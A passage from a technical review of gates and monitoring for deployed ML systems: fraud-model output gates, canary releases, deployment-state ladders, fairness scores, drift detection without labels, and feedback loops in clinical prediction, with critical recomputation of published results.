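- $g_I$, intent conformance, is the share of format checks that the output passes, for example whether every required field is present.
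- $g_F$, traceability, is the share of required records that accompany the output, such as the model version and the source of the data.
- $g_V$, verification, averages three checks: how unusual the input looks next to the training data, how confident the model is, and how many input values fall within the range seen in training.

If $G$ reaches an upper limit, the gate releases the output. If $G$ is at or below a lower limit, the gate blocks the output and escalates the case. If $G$ is between the limits, the output goes to "remediation", which here meant attaching an explanation and a flag.

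A search procedure chose the settings that prevented the most error cost per unit of cost the gate imposed. It put 90% of the weight on verification and 10% on format, with limits of 0.68 and 0.72. Traceability got no weight because Al Shehri had deleted records at random, so missing records were unrelated to whether predictions were wrong. An organisation with a legal duty to keep such records can set a minimum weight for traceability, but a minimum of 0.3 cut the share of severely abnormal inputs caught from 97% to 84%. Al Shehri suggests a separate veto where the duty is absolute, which seems better.

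The dataset has 284,807 transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. Al Shehri trained the model on the earliest 227,845 and tested it on the remaining 56,962, which included 75 frauds. The model made only 27 mistakes, nearly all of them missed frauds. To these Al Shehri added 100 artificial requests, made by multiplying the values in real transactions and adding noise. The strength of the distortion decided almost everything:

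| Values multiplied by | Distorted requests caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 69 |
| 8 | 99 |

A gate with this profile would be good at detecting a broken data feed, such as one that starts sending amounts in the wrong unit, but nearly useless against the gradual drift that degraded the hospital models during the pandemic. The gate relied mostly on its check for unusual inputs, and without that check it caught 1 of the 100 most distorted requests.

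The gate also caught 16 of the 38 wrong predictions, or 42% (95% confidence interval 28% to 58%). That figure overstates how well it catches ordinary mistakes. The 38 comprise 27 ordinary mistakes and 11 wrong predictions on distorted requests, and subtracting the published totals shows that the gate caught all 11 errors on distorted requests but only about 5 of the 27 ordinary ones. A fraud that the model misses presumably looks like a normal purchase, and the model classifies it as one with high confidence, so none of the three verification checks would register a problem.

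The settings don't transfer well. When Al Shehri fitted the limits on a sample of 20,000 transactions and applied them to the full dataset, the gate sent about 2,825 requests to remediation and its interception rate fell to 40%. The test is also open to some doubt. Al Shehri describes tuning the gate on one half of the test stream and reporting results on the other, but the reported decisions add up to 57,062, which is the whole test period plus the 100 artificial requests.

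### What the 82% reduction consists of

Al Shehri's headline comparison applies the same checks to the same requests (with the most severe distortion) and varies only when they happen:

| Arrangement | Errors detected | Errors prevented | Cost of errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 1,270 |
| Outside monitor sampling 10% of outputs | 10 | 0 | 1,270 |
| Post-hoc assessment of every output | 104 | 0 | 1,270 |
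| Gate before release | 104 | 104 | 230 |

The gate reduced the cost of released errors by 82%. The monitor and the post-hoc assessment scored zero by definition, because the experiment counts an error as prevented only if the output is stopped before release. The comparison measures the value of acting before release on the assumption that nobody acts afterwards. But a bank that found dozens of corrupted requests in a morning's assessment could repair the feed before the afternoon and reverse some of the charges.

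The table also counts some correct predictions as errors. The experiment assigns a cost of 10 units to every wrong prediction and to every prediction on a distorted request, right or wrong. Of the 104 errors counted as prevented, 88 were correct predictions. If only wrong predictions count, the gate reduces the cost from 380 to 220, or by 42%. Without the artificial requests, it reduces the cost from 270 to about 220, or by 19%. The gate blocked only 99 outputs in all, so at least five of the 104 went to remediation instead, and a flagged output may still go out.

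A lucky answer should arguably count as a failure. Fraud is so rare that a model fed nonsense will usually be right if it says "no fraud", and a bank would not want to depend on that. But if the concern is a corrupted feed, a single alarm on the feed would be enough, without a gate on every transaction.

Whether the gate saves more than it costs also depends on what counts as harm. Al Shehri divides the cost of the errors the gate prevents by the cost of running it, including delays, remediation and wrongly blocked outputs. The ratio is 4.52 when unreliable but correct outputs count as harm. When only wrong predictions count, it is 0.51 or 0.69, depending on the prices used, so the gate costs more than it saves. Most of the running cost in the favourable case is an assumed price for a delay of 3.74 milliseconds per request. If that delay cost nothing, the ratio of 0.51 would rise to about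 1.6.

A high ratio can also come from a gate that does very little. When Al Shehri removed the check for unusual inputs, the ratio rose about eightfold because the gate then rarely intervened and so imposed almost no burden. Al Shehri recommends reporting the ratio alongside the share of known bad cases the gate catches.

### When the gate itself stops working

A gate that every output must pass through can bring the whole service down with it. Its designers have to choose in advance between fail-open, where outputs pass unchecked while the gate is broken, and fail-closed, where the broken gate blocks them. Al Shehri simulated both policies:

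| Requests on which the gate fails | Fail-open: outputs released unchecked | Fail-closed: correct outputs denied | Benefit-to-cost ratio, open / closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 57 | 57 | 4.52 / 3.62 |
| 1% | 575 | 574 | 4.48 / 1.29 |
| 5% | 2,863 | 2,855 | 4.29 / 0.34 |

Fail-open looks much better here because bad outputs are rare. Of the 575 outputs released unchecked at a 1% failure rate, about one was wrong or unreliable. Fail-closed would be better only if releasing a bad output did several hundred times as much harm as denying a good one. That could be true of a drug dose but is far from true of most card payments.

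The simulation probably makes fail-open look safer than it would be in practice, because it treats the gate's failures as unrelated to the model's errors. A real gate may well fail just when traffic surges or data arrive malformed. On Al Shehri's small test server, the slowest 1% of requests took about 7 milliseconds when requests arrived one at a time and more than 800 milliseconds when 64 arrived together.

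Blocking isn't the cautious choice for an alerting system. If a gate on a sepsis model fails closed and nothing else happens, clinicians get no alerts about patients with sepsis. When the gate fails closed, the fallback has to take over, with enough nurses available to do the work.

### Five models vote on a brain scan

A gate can also treat disagreement between models as a sign that an output may be wrong, even when the output comes from a commercial product whose internal workings are secret. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested this at Stanford on a commercial program that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. Their Ensembled Monitoring Model has five separately trained neural networks that examine the same scan and each give a yes-or-no answer on whether it shows bleeding.

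The advice to the radiologist depends on how many of the five agree with the commercial program. If all five agree, confidence goes up. If the program reports a bleed and no more than two agree, confidence goes down and the radiologist should look more closely. If it reports no bleed, confidence goes down only if all five disagree.

As it stands this is a monitor. It would become a gate if the hospital withheld the program's result whenever confidence was low.

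Fang and colleagues tested the system on 2,919 scans and recalculated the results for groups in which 30%, 15% or 5% of patients had a bleed. They compared the percentage gain in accuracy with the percentage of false alarms, meaning flags on results that were correct. Those percentages have different bases, so it is easier to convert them into scans. Per 1,000 scans, the published rates imply roughly the following:

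| Patients with a bleed | "No bleed" results: errors flagged / false alarms | "Bleed" results: errors flagged / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 23 / 11 | 8 / 9 |
| 150 | 11 / 13 | 10 / 5 |
| 50 | 4 / 14 | 11 / 1 |

The alerts on "no bleed" results become less useful as bleeds become rarer. They flag about 19% of the bleeds that the program missed and about 1.6% of the correct all-clears. These rates change little with prevalence, but the number of patients in each group changes. With 50 bleeds per 1,000 scans, the program misses only about 20, while more than 900 correct all-clears can still trigger a false alarm. Alerts on "bleed" results become more useful as bleeds become rarer, because a larger share of the program's positive results are wrong (more than half in a mostly healthy group).

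One hospital may therefore need different rules in different departments. At Stanford, bleeds appeared in about 35% of inpatient scans and 7% of emergency scans.

The study concludes that at low prevalence the false alarms on "no bleed" results outweigh the gain. This conclusion treats a missed bleed and an unnecessary second look as equally bad. Radiologists might think it worthwhile to re-examine 18 scans to find four missed bleeds. But they would find all four only if they corrected every flagged error, and no radiologists acted on the alerts in the study.

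Unanimous mistakes are harder to deal with. The program was wrong on 592 scans, and on 138 of them all five networks agreed with it. The published counts imply that 117 of these were missed bleeds, 22% of all the bleeds the program missed. If the networks erred independently, all five would miss the same one of those bleeds only about 3% of the time, even if each network missed half of them. But they had learned the same task from the same public collection of scans, and they failed on the same faint bleeds. In those cases the system would have told the radiologist to be more confident in a wrong all-clear. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) also reports that performance differed by sex, age and race, probably because the training scans under-represented some groups or differed from the test scans. If a hospital let radiologists spend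 less time on a scan because all five networks agreed, it would remove the check that these patients most needed.

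## Gates that change the state of a whole deployment

If a sepsis model starts missing more patients, the increase shows up only in metrics computed over many cases, and by then the model's outputs for those cases have taken effect. A gate on aggregate metrics can't undo those outputs, but it changes what the system may do with every later case by moving it to another deployment state.

### A ladder of states

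Designers usually arrange the deployment states as a ladder, from full use down to suspension, and write a rule that assigns a state to each combination of metrics. Starting from Boston's false negative rate of 38% and false positive rate of 12.4%, a hospital might use the following ladder, in which all the limits are invented:

| State | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | Up to 43% | Up to 15% |
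| Human review | 43–48%: a nurse also screens patients the model did not flag | 15–20%: a nurse checks each alert before it reaches the doctor |
| Suspended | Above 48%: a nurse screens everyone with the bedside score | Above 20%: the same |

When the metrics call for different states, the simplest rule is to number the states 0, 1 and 2 and take the highest number:

$$s = \max(s_{\text{FNR}},\ s_{\text{FPR}})$$

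The hospital would suspend the model if it had a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 21%, even though that false negative rate is close to normal.

The middle row needs two different responses. If the model is missing patients, a nurse who checks every alert can't help them, because they never set off an alert. A ladder that ranks its states only by severity doesn't distinguish between the two responses.

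With an intermediate state, a false alarm also leads to a few days of extra checking instead of a needless suspension. This is much less disruptive, so the hospital can set the first limit closer to the model's normal performance.

### Silent running, then a few cases, then all of them

The commonest ladder in practice controls the release of a new model. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) sets out four stages, which apply to new hardware or serving software as well as to new models:

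1. Offline check. Engineers test the candidate on a fixed set of inputs. A severe violation stops it, and a lesser one either blocks promotion or confines the candidate to a guarded configuration.
2. Silent running, which engineers call shadow traffic. The candidate receives copies of live requests, and the software records its outputs without delivering them.
3. Canary release. The candidate handles a small share of live cases.
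4. Full release, if the candidate stays within its limits for a set period at the largest canary share.

*Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting anomalies in shipping, raises a candidate model's share of traffic from 5% to 25%, 50% and then 100%, and can reject the model at every gate. But its live service could host only one model at a time, so this canary rollout never moved any real traffic, though someone who read only the code might well have assumed it did. The published results come from synthetic drills.

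Hospitals rely heavily on the silent stage. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto in which the model runs on live data but no clinician sees its predictions. The clinical team then decides whether the model is accurate and useful enough to release. The trial's length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts.

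This stage can take a very long time when the outcome is rare. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions in six months. The model predicted length of stay, which is eventually known for every admission. If a sepsis model ran silently over the same number of stays, there would be only about 35 cases of sepsis at Boston's rate. An estimated false negative rate of 38% would then have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

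Silent running can establish local accuracy, performance by group and the number of alerts to expect, but not what staff will do with the alerts. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that once a model triggers action, it becomes part of an intervention, and the question is whether the whole workflow improves outcomes. Answering that question requires a comparison in live use.

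Hospitals have little guidance on this. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of silent trials, which found that hospitals vary widely in how they run them and what they measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. In Toronto, a model must pass a gate controlled by the clinical team to go live. After that, the published process is mostly monitoring, with nightly checks for drift sent to a dashboard.

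### What staged release costs

The most detailed test of staged release, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026), produced unfavorable results. Its controller decides when to retrain a model and whether to keep the retrained version. It retrains only if a drift detector has fired, at least 70% of the labels for the training period have arrived, and the current model's accuracy has dropped by a set amount. If the detector fires but either of the other conditions is not met, the controller alerts staff.

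The retrained model first handles 20% of cases and then all of them, while the old model keeps making predictions in the background. The controller restores the old model if the new one is clearly less accurate, if the input data look corrupt, or if the new model does worse than always predicting the commonest outcome. To stay in place, the new model must also win enough of the cases on which exactly one of the two models is right:

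$$z = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}} \geq 1$$

Here $n_{\text{new}}$ counts the cases that only the new model got right, and $n_{\text{old}}$ counts those that only the old model got right. If there are 100 such cases in total, the new model must be right in at least 55. This test is lenient because a model no better than the old one would pass it about one time in six.

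Each stage has to wait for labels. When labels arrive 800 cases late, the cycle from the start of the drift to full release takes about 6,390 cases. That is just over three days for a system that makes 2,000 decisions a day, and more than ten months for one that makes 20.

Sadeghian and colleagues found that avoiding the wait by rejecting any new model that often disagrees with the old one can reject a correct model. When the relation between inputs and outcomes has reversed, a correct new model disagrees with the outdated one on nearly every case. Their controller instead checks whether the new model gives the same answer every time while the old model's answers still vary.

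The controller was tested on 13 data streams, including flight and weather records, some with artificial drift. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When one retraining lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction, removing the canary (and with it the rollback) improved the score on 11 streams and worsened it on one. On a stream of forest-cover data, the controller with the canary retrained about 61 times per run, compared with 99 without it, and scored about 14,000 points lower. These figures imply that the canary would improve the score on that stream only if one retraining lowered it as much as roughly 370 errors or more.

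This is probably because the canary favours the old model, which has often deteriorated by the time the controller retrains. Each extra check keeps the old model in use for longer. When a hospital introduces its first sepsis model, the existing care hasn't become worse, so the only loss from waiting is the benefit the model would have brought. Staged release therefore seems better suited to introducing a new system than to replacing a failing one.

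The score weights every error equally, and a hospital could reasonably accept a lower average to avoid a disastrous release. But the evidence that a canary protects against such releases is also weak. Of two simpler controllers that differed only in the canary, the one with it had a smaller largest drop in accuracy on only six of the 13 streams.

Rolling back to an old model can also be harder than it looks. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) notes that the old model may depend on older feature definitions and data transformations, which engineers then have to restore too.

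### The triple-gate proposal

Moving a system down the ladder requires a trigger, an action and a person who approves the next step. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, March 2026) specifies all three. It proposes three gates at each of four stages: data collection, training, deployment and monitoring. A metric gate checks performance and safety, a governance gate checks legal and procedural duties, and an "eco" gate checks carbon and water budgets. The possible decisions are pass, block and throttle (limit use).

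| Scenario | Trigger | Action | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair data | The gap between groups in favourable outcomes exceeds its limit for a language group | Block promotion and open a repair ticket with examples | A responsible-AI reviewer, after a fresh pass |
| More toxic output after training | Average toxicity exceeds its limit, or the model blocks too little misuse | Block, return to the last version that passed, and retest | The safety lead |
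| Emissions over budget | Projected emissions per query exceed the regional budget | Throttle or block, and propose a smaller model | The platform owner, who records the trade-offs |

None of these scenarios starts with a failure in live use. For a chatbot in live use, Catapang suggests retraining if the distribution of its responses shifts by more than a set amount over 30 days, or if users report more than five harms in a month, but doesn't work through who would approve each decision.

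A limit needs precise wording. In one example, a chatbot recommends refunds to 65% of one group and 55% of another, a difference of 0.10. Catapang writes that a limit of "> 0.1" would flag this result, but 0.10 is not greater than 0.1, so software that followed the rule would let it through.

Catapang publishes a plan for testing the design but makes no empirical claims for it. Reviewers who don't know the gate's decisions would label 150 proposed changes and 40 live incidents as safe or risky. Comparing their labels with the gate's decisions would show how often the gate blocks safe items and passes risky ones. Forty incidents may be too few. Even if all 40 were risky and the gate missed four, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%.

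### Operational AI Deployment Assurance

In May 2026, Alsayed proposed a ladder driven by a single score, under the name Operational AI Deployment Assurance. The case for it is that most AI governance is "observational": organisations measure and report, but they often haven't settled when a bad result should lead to restriction, repair or suspension. Alsayed would keep the existing measurements and use them to decide which of five states the system is in:

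- Deployable: use continues under standard monitoring.
- Restricted: the organisation limits use and increases oversight.
- Reassessment required: staff review the system and possible repairs before deployment continues.
- Escalated governance: the problem goes to a higher level of oversight, with restrictions in the meantime.
- Blocked deployment: the organisation prevents or suspends use until the system is stable.

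The criticism is fair to many organisations, but whether the proposal does better depends largely on its Deployment Assurance Score (DAS). The score subtracts each of four measurements from 1 and takes a weighted average of the results. Because the weights add up to 1, this is the same as:

$$DAS = 1 - (\alpha\,FDI + \beta\,\Delta FPR + \gamma\,\Delta FNR + \delta\,TSZ)$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the weights, and a higher score means more confidence in continued use. The other symbols are as follows:

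- $\Delta FPR$ is the difference between the highest and lowest false positive rate of any group.
- $\Delta FNR$ is the same difference for the false negative rate.
- $FDI$, the Fairness Disagreement Index, measures how far fairness metrics conflict. It compares metrics in pairs, averaging how differently they score the groups (after rescaling each metric to run from 0 to 1) and how differently they rank them. Zero means complete agreement.
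- $TSZ$ stands for Threshold Stability Zone but is a number: the rate at which $FDI$ changes as the decision cut-off moves.

Two of the four inputs don't fit the formula well. The index, FDI, has no upper limit, partly because differences in rank can grow with the number of groups. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports values of 1.10 to 1.14 for one face-recognition model, which would make $1 - FDI$ negative. That test grouped people by the first letter of their names rather than by demographic group.

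The index may also indicate disagreement where there is none. In one of that paper's tables, accuracy falls steadily from group A to group D while both error rates rise, so all three metrics rank the groups identically. But the published formula has no step to account for high accuracy being good and a high error rate being bad. Applied literally to that table, it gives an index of about 0.91, compared with about 0.02 when accuracy is reversed.

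A different problem with $TSZ$ is that its size depends on the units of the cut-off. If a vendor rescaled its scores from 0–1 to 0–100, $TSZ$ would shrink a hundredfold and the assurance score would rise, although the system would make the same decisions.

### Recomputing the published scores

Alsayed applies the score to three versions of a face-recognition model tested on FairFace, a public collection of face images. One is the baseline. The other two attempt to repair it, by balancing the training batches or by using focal loss, a training method that gives more weight to difficult examples. The column headed "Equal weights" is a recalculation from the published inputs and doesn't appear in Alsayed's paper:

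| Model | FDI | ΔFPR | ΔFNR | TSZ | Published DAS | Equal weights | Published state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.68 | 0.304 | 0.694 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Escalated governance |
| Balanced batches | 0.41 | 0.206 | 0.424 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.67 | Restricted |
| Focal loss | 0.62 | 0.304 | 0.701 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.50 | Reassessment required |

Equal weights reproduce the first score but not the other two, and no fixed set of non-negative weights reproduces all three. The balanced model reaches 0.71 only with a lot of weight on its best components, the false positive gap and $TSZ$. But those are also the baseline's best components, so the baseline's score rises too. With the baseline held at 0.48, the balanced model scores at most 0.68, with about 57% of the weight on $FDI$ and 43% on the false positive gap. Any weights that give the balanced model 0.71 give the baseline at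 least 0.54.

Rounding can't explain a gap that large. Either the weights differed between models, in which case the scores aren't comparable, or the published scores don't come from the formula. Alsayed reports choosing the weights by judgement but doesn't publish them. The three models rank in the same order either way. Alsayed also doesn't publish the score limits that separate the states, so readers can't tell whether a score of 0.67 would have changed the balanced model's state.

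Alsayed also produced the changes of state offline, by varying the decision cut-off on the face data and assigning a state to each range, from "blocked" at 0.20 to 0.35 to "deployable" at 0.78 to 0.90. Nothing about the system or its users changed over time. An operator could move the deployment from "reassessment required" to "deployable" just by raising the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.80, which would normally make the system miss more true matches.

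Healthcare appears in the evaluation only as a point of reference, and Alsayed acknowledges that the study did not evaluate fully real-time deployment. The states are meant to support people's judgement rather than change permissions automatically, which is defensible for high-stakes systems. But the published framework has no trigger limits and no rule for what happens if nobody decides, so an organisation that adopted it as published would have more detailed monitoring but no requirement to act on it.

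### One score or separate limits

The main problem with a weighted sum is that a good result on one metric can cancel a bad result on another, and publishing the weights would not solve it. With equal weights, the score stays the same if the false negative gap widens by ten points while the false positive gap narrows by ten. An invented system might miss 85% of true matches in one group and 5% in another, a gap of 80 points. If its $FDI$ were 0.20, its false positive gap 0.02 and its $TSZ$ 0.05, it would score 0.73 with equal weights, higher than any of Alsayed's three models.

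A milder version of this happens in Alsayed's results. The focal-loss model was less accurate than the baseline (75.1% against 78.1%), and its average false positive and false negative rates were both higher. The false positive gap stayed the same and the false negative gap widened slightly. The model's score still rose from 0.48 to 0.52 because $FDI$ and $TSZ$ had fallen. This improved its state from "escalated governance" to "reassessment required", so a hospital or police force that followed the score would have relaxed its controls on a worse model.

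Catapang's rule avoids this by blocking if any metric crosses its own limit. With an invented limit of 50 points on the false negative gap, the gate would block the system in the example above, the baseline and the focal-loss model, but would allow the balanced model if it met the other limits. Staff would also know at once which metric caused the block, whereas with a combined score they would first have to work out which metric made it fall. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI before release, similarly favours several metrics with confidence intervals over one combined fairness number.

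Each separate limit adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of ten metrics has a 1% chance of crossing its limit by chance on any given night, and they vary independently, false alarms will close the gate on nearly 10% of nights. It helps to set hard limits only for the few metrics that would justify a change of state by themselves, and to leave the rest on a dashboard.

A combined score would also detect a system that is barely within every limit, which separate limits would miss. The hospital can cover that case with an explicit rule, such as suspending the system when two metrics are in the human-review range.

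## Choosing what to measure when the true outcome arrives late

A hospital can apply the limits on a ladder of deployment states only if it knows its current error rates, and calculating those requires labels, the record of what happened to each patient. Sepsis labels arrive within days, but labels for the University of Pennsylvania's mortality algorithm took up to 180 days. Some labels never arrive, because when a doctor treats a flagged patient who then stays well, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment.

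A gate can wait for labels, or it can use a proxy metric, which is available immediately and stands in for accuracy. The usual proxies are the system's inputs, outputs and confidence, the number of alerts, and how often staff agree with the system. A change in any of these can have harmless causes, and some serious failures leave most of them unchanged.

### What each proxy can detect

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses "covariate shift" for drift in the inputs, "label shift" for drift in the outcomes, and "concept shift" for drift in the relation between them. Concept shift can make a once-accurate model unreliable. For example, a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccines existed would dangerously overestimate the risk of death after vaccination became widespread (*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*).

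Most proxies can't detect concept shift when the inputs look the same as before. A fixed model's outputs depend only on its inputs, so its predictions, confidence and number of alerts will look the same too. For example, if vaccination isn't among the inputs, vaccinated patients get the same predicted risk as earlier patients with the same X-rays. Metrics based only on the model's inputs and outputs would hardly change even as its predictions became badly wrong.

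Input drift is most useful for finding broken equipment and data feeds, which produce badly distorted inputs like those the gate on fraud predictions caught. But a hospital model may have dozens of inputs, many of which barely affect its predictions, so a gate on input drift will produce a lot of false alarms.

The distribution of a model's outputs doesn't shift when an input changes in a way the model ignores, so monitoring it avoids some false alarms. But the overall distribution may look normal even if predicted risks rise for older patients and fall for younger ones. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, warns that stable totals can conceal drift in vulnerable groups, so it's worth tracking outputs by group as well.

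Alert volume is a cruder version of the same proxy, since it counts only the outputs above the decision cut-off. Staff understand it easily and notice when it changes. However, a surge may result from a faulty model or from more sick patients, and hospitals faced this ambiguity when sepsis alerts surged in 2020. A model that flags 140 patients in every 1,000 can also start flagging the wrong 140 without any change in volume.

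Falling confidence can indicate that a model is receiving unfamiliar or ambiguous cases, but it won't reveal mistakes the model makes confidently. Confidence can also become unreliable. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven acute kidney injury models for nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. A gate that used those predicted risks to estimate its own error rate would have produced inaccurate estimates.

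Of these proxies, only agreement between staff and the system adds information from outside the model. A doctor who knows that a patient is vaccinated can reject a risk estimate that doesn't account for it, so a rise in overrides may reveal concept shift. But agreement can't reveal mistakes that staff also make. It also rises when staff stop checking the system's output, so a gate that closes only when agreement falls would stay open as over-reliance grew.

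### Drift is not the same as harm

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should test for a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate hypotheses. A Toronto study shows how much the results can depend on what changed.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model made a daily estimate of each patient's risk of dying in hospital within the next two weeks. To look for drift without labels, they tested whether the model's outputs for two groups of patients could plausibly have come from the same distribution. They chose this method after comparing it with several alternatives on artificially distorted data.

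| Change tested | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and more so at younger ages |
| Men compared with women | No |
| Admissions from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Fewer BNP or D-dimer blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
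| COVID-19 pandemic | Not overall, but yes in April 2020 |

In the blood test rows, an upgrade to the test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, produced no detectable shift, though such a change might worry a hospital. But after one hospital started ordering fewer tests for BNP (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer (used to look for blood clots), the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A hospital that tracked only equipment upgrades would have missed the change in ordering.

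Whether a shift counts as harmful also depends on the measure. When the model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over. For younger patients, the AUC rose by 0.07, but a measure that puts more weight on identifying the few who die fell by 0.26.

The detector shows only that something has changed. Subasri and colleagues established the harm afterwards by comparing predictions with recorded deaths. Repairing the model also required labels. Their best updating scheme retrained it on the previous 60 days of data when the detector found a shift, and the window was that long partly to allow for late labels. They report that this improved the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model alone. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance. Either its performance collapsed or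 the 0.44 is a misprint, so that figure shouldn't be used to estimate how much drift-triggered updating helps.

### Estimating harm without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, try to detect the harm directly. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a second model, on cases that already have labels, to estimate how large the main model's error will be on each case.
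2. On further labelled cases, find a level of estimated error that separates large errors from small ones reasonably well. Cases above it are "flagged".
3. In live use, track the share of cases flagged.
4. Raise an alarm when that share has risen by more than chance and a chosen tolerance would explain. (The sequential test that allows for repeated checking belongs with the choice of trigger limit.)

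The second model doesn't have to be accurate. It only has to put most of the bad cases above most of the good ones, and in the experiments it usually explained less than 30% of the variation in error. The method allows for its mistakes with a simple bound:

$$P_{\text{now}}(\text{large error}) \geq P_{\text{now}}(\text{flagged}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{flagged, small error})$$

Suppose the second model now flags 30% of cases, and that it wrongly flagged 4% of the earlier labelled cases, meaning the main model had handled those cases well. If that 4% share has not risen, at least 26% of current cases have large errors. Amoukou and colleagues prove that false alarms stay within a chosen rate if this condition holds, and they found only small violations of it in realistic data. A new group of patients who look difficult but are easy to classify would make the condition fail.

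Their experiments also show that drift is often harmless. They trained models on data with most of one subgroup removed, then gradually put the subgroup back, which should make harmful shifts likely. Yet even when the test could use the true errors, it found a harmful rise in large errors in only 2,971 of 7,273 shifts, or 41%. By that measure, a gate that closed on every shift would have closed unnecessarily 59% of the time.

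Without labels, the method caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. It caught a smaller share of natural shifts. For each US state and Puerto Rico, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran it on the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and about 2% of its alarms were false. They counted any rise in error as harm, however small, so some of the missed shifts may not have mattered much.

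For a gate, this means an alarm deserves a prompt response, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the system is fine. The biggest gap is again concept shift, where the inputs stay the same but the outcomes change. The second model learned from old cases which patients are difficult, so it will keep flagging the same share of patients after such a shift.

### When a correct alert looks like a mistake

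Getting labels doesn't always solve the problem, because the system may have changed the outcomes they record. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and prevent the drop, an evaluator who compares predictions with outcomes will count the warning as a false positive.

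In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless somebody intervenes. The model flags 100 patients, including 31 of those 50. Treatment prevents deterioration in 20 of the 31.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 31 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 19 of 900 | 19 of 900 |
| Share of alerts that look right | 31% | 11% |
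| Apparent false negative rate | 38% (19 of 50) | 63% (19 of 30) |

The model is equally good in both columns. But a gate that closes when the false negative rate passes 48%, as in the earlier sepsis example, would close in the second column because the treatment worked. Up to 20 more patients in every 1,000 would then deteriorate, depending on the fallback. If the model kept running silently, its measured false negative rate would return to 38% and the gate might reopen, then close again once doctors resumed treatment.

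The loop can also make a bad model look good. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient who has had a stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%, is refused the machine and dies. When the hospital retrains the model on such cases, the prediction for similar patients falls to 0%. The model now looks highly accurate, so a gate that checks accuracy would let the hospital keep using it while patients who might have survived were refused treatment.

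### Correcting for treatment

The simplest remedy is to look only at untreated patients, whose outcomes the alert didn't alter. But the model rated most of them as low-risk, so their overall error rate is little guide to the error rate among the rest. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the comparison can still work if the monitor checks whether the event has become more or less common among untreated patients with the same predicted risk.

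This requires that either the decision to treat depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts that the monitor accounts for, or any remaining difference between untreated patients and patients in general stays constant over time. A doctor who relies on an unrecorded impression of the patient breaks the first condition but not necessarily the second.

The method was tested on 2,434 surgical records from San Francisco, with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. Patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs counted as treated. The alarm came in late 2020, although the change appeared from the chart to have begun in May. The department had changed how it used the drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, so staff would still have had to find the cause.

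This kind of monitoring is harder when doctors trust the model. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50%, which left very few untreated high-risk patients to check. When the model's performance fell mainly in that group, the drop took much longer to detect than when doctors trusted the model less.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares further remedies in simulations of a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors book a follow-up appointment when the predicted risk is high.

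Reweighting gives more influence to patients who got the less common treatment. If nine in ten patients at a certain risk get an appointment, each patient without one counts ten times, to also represent the nine who got one. The hospital first needs to observe for a period how doctors make these decisions. The method fails if everyone at that risk gets an appointment, which is more likely when the model is more accurate.

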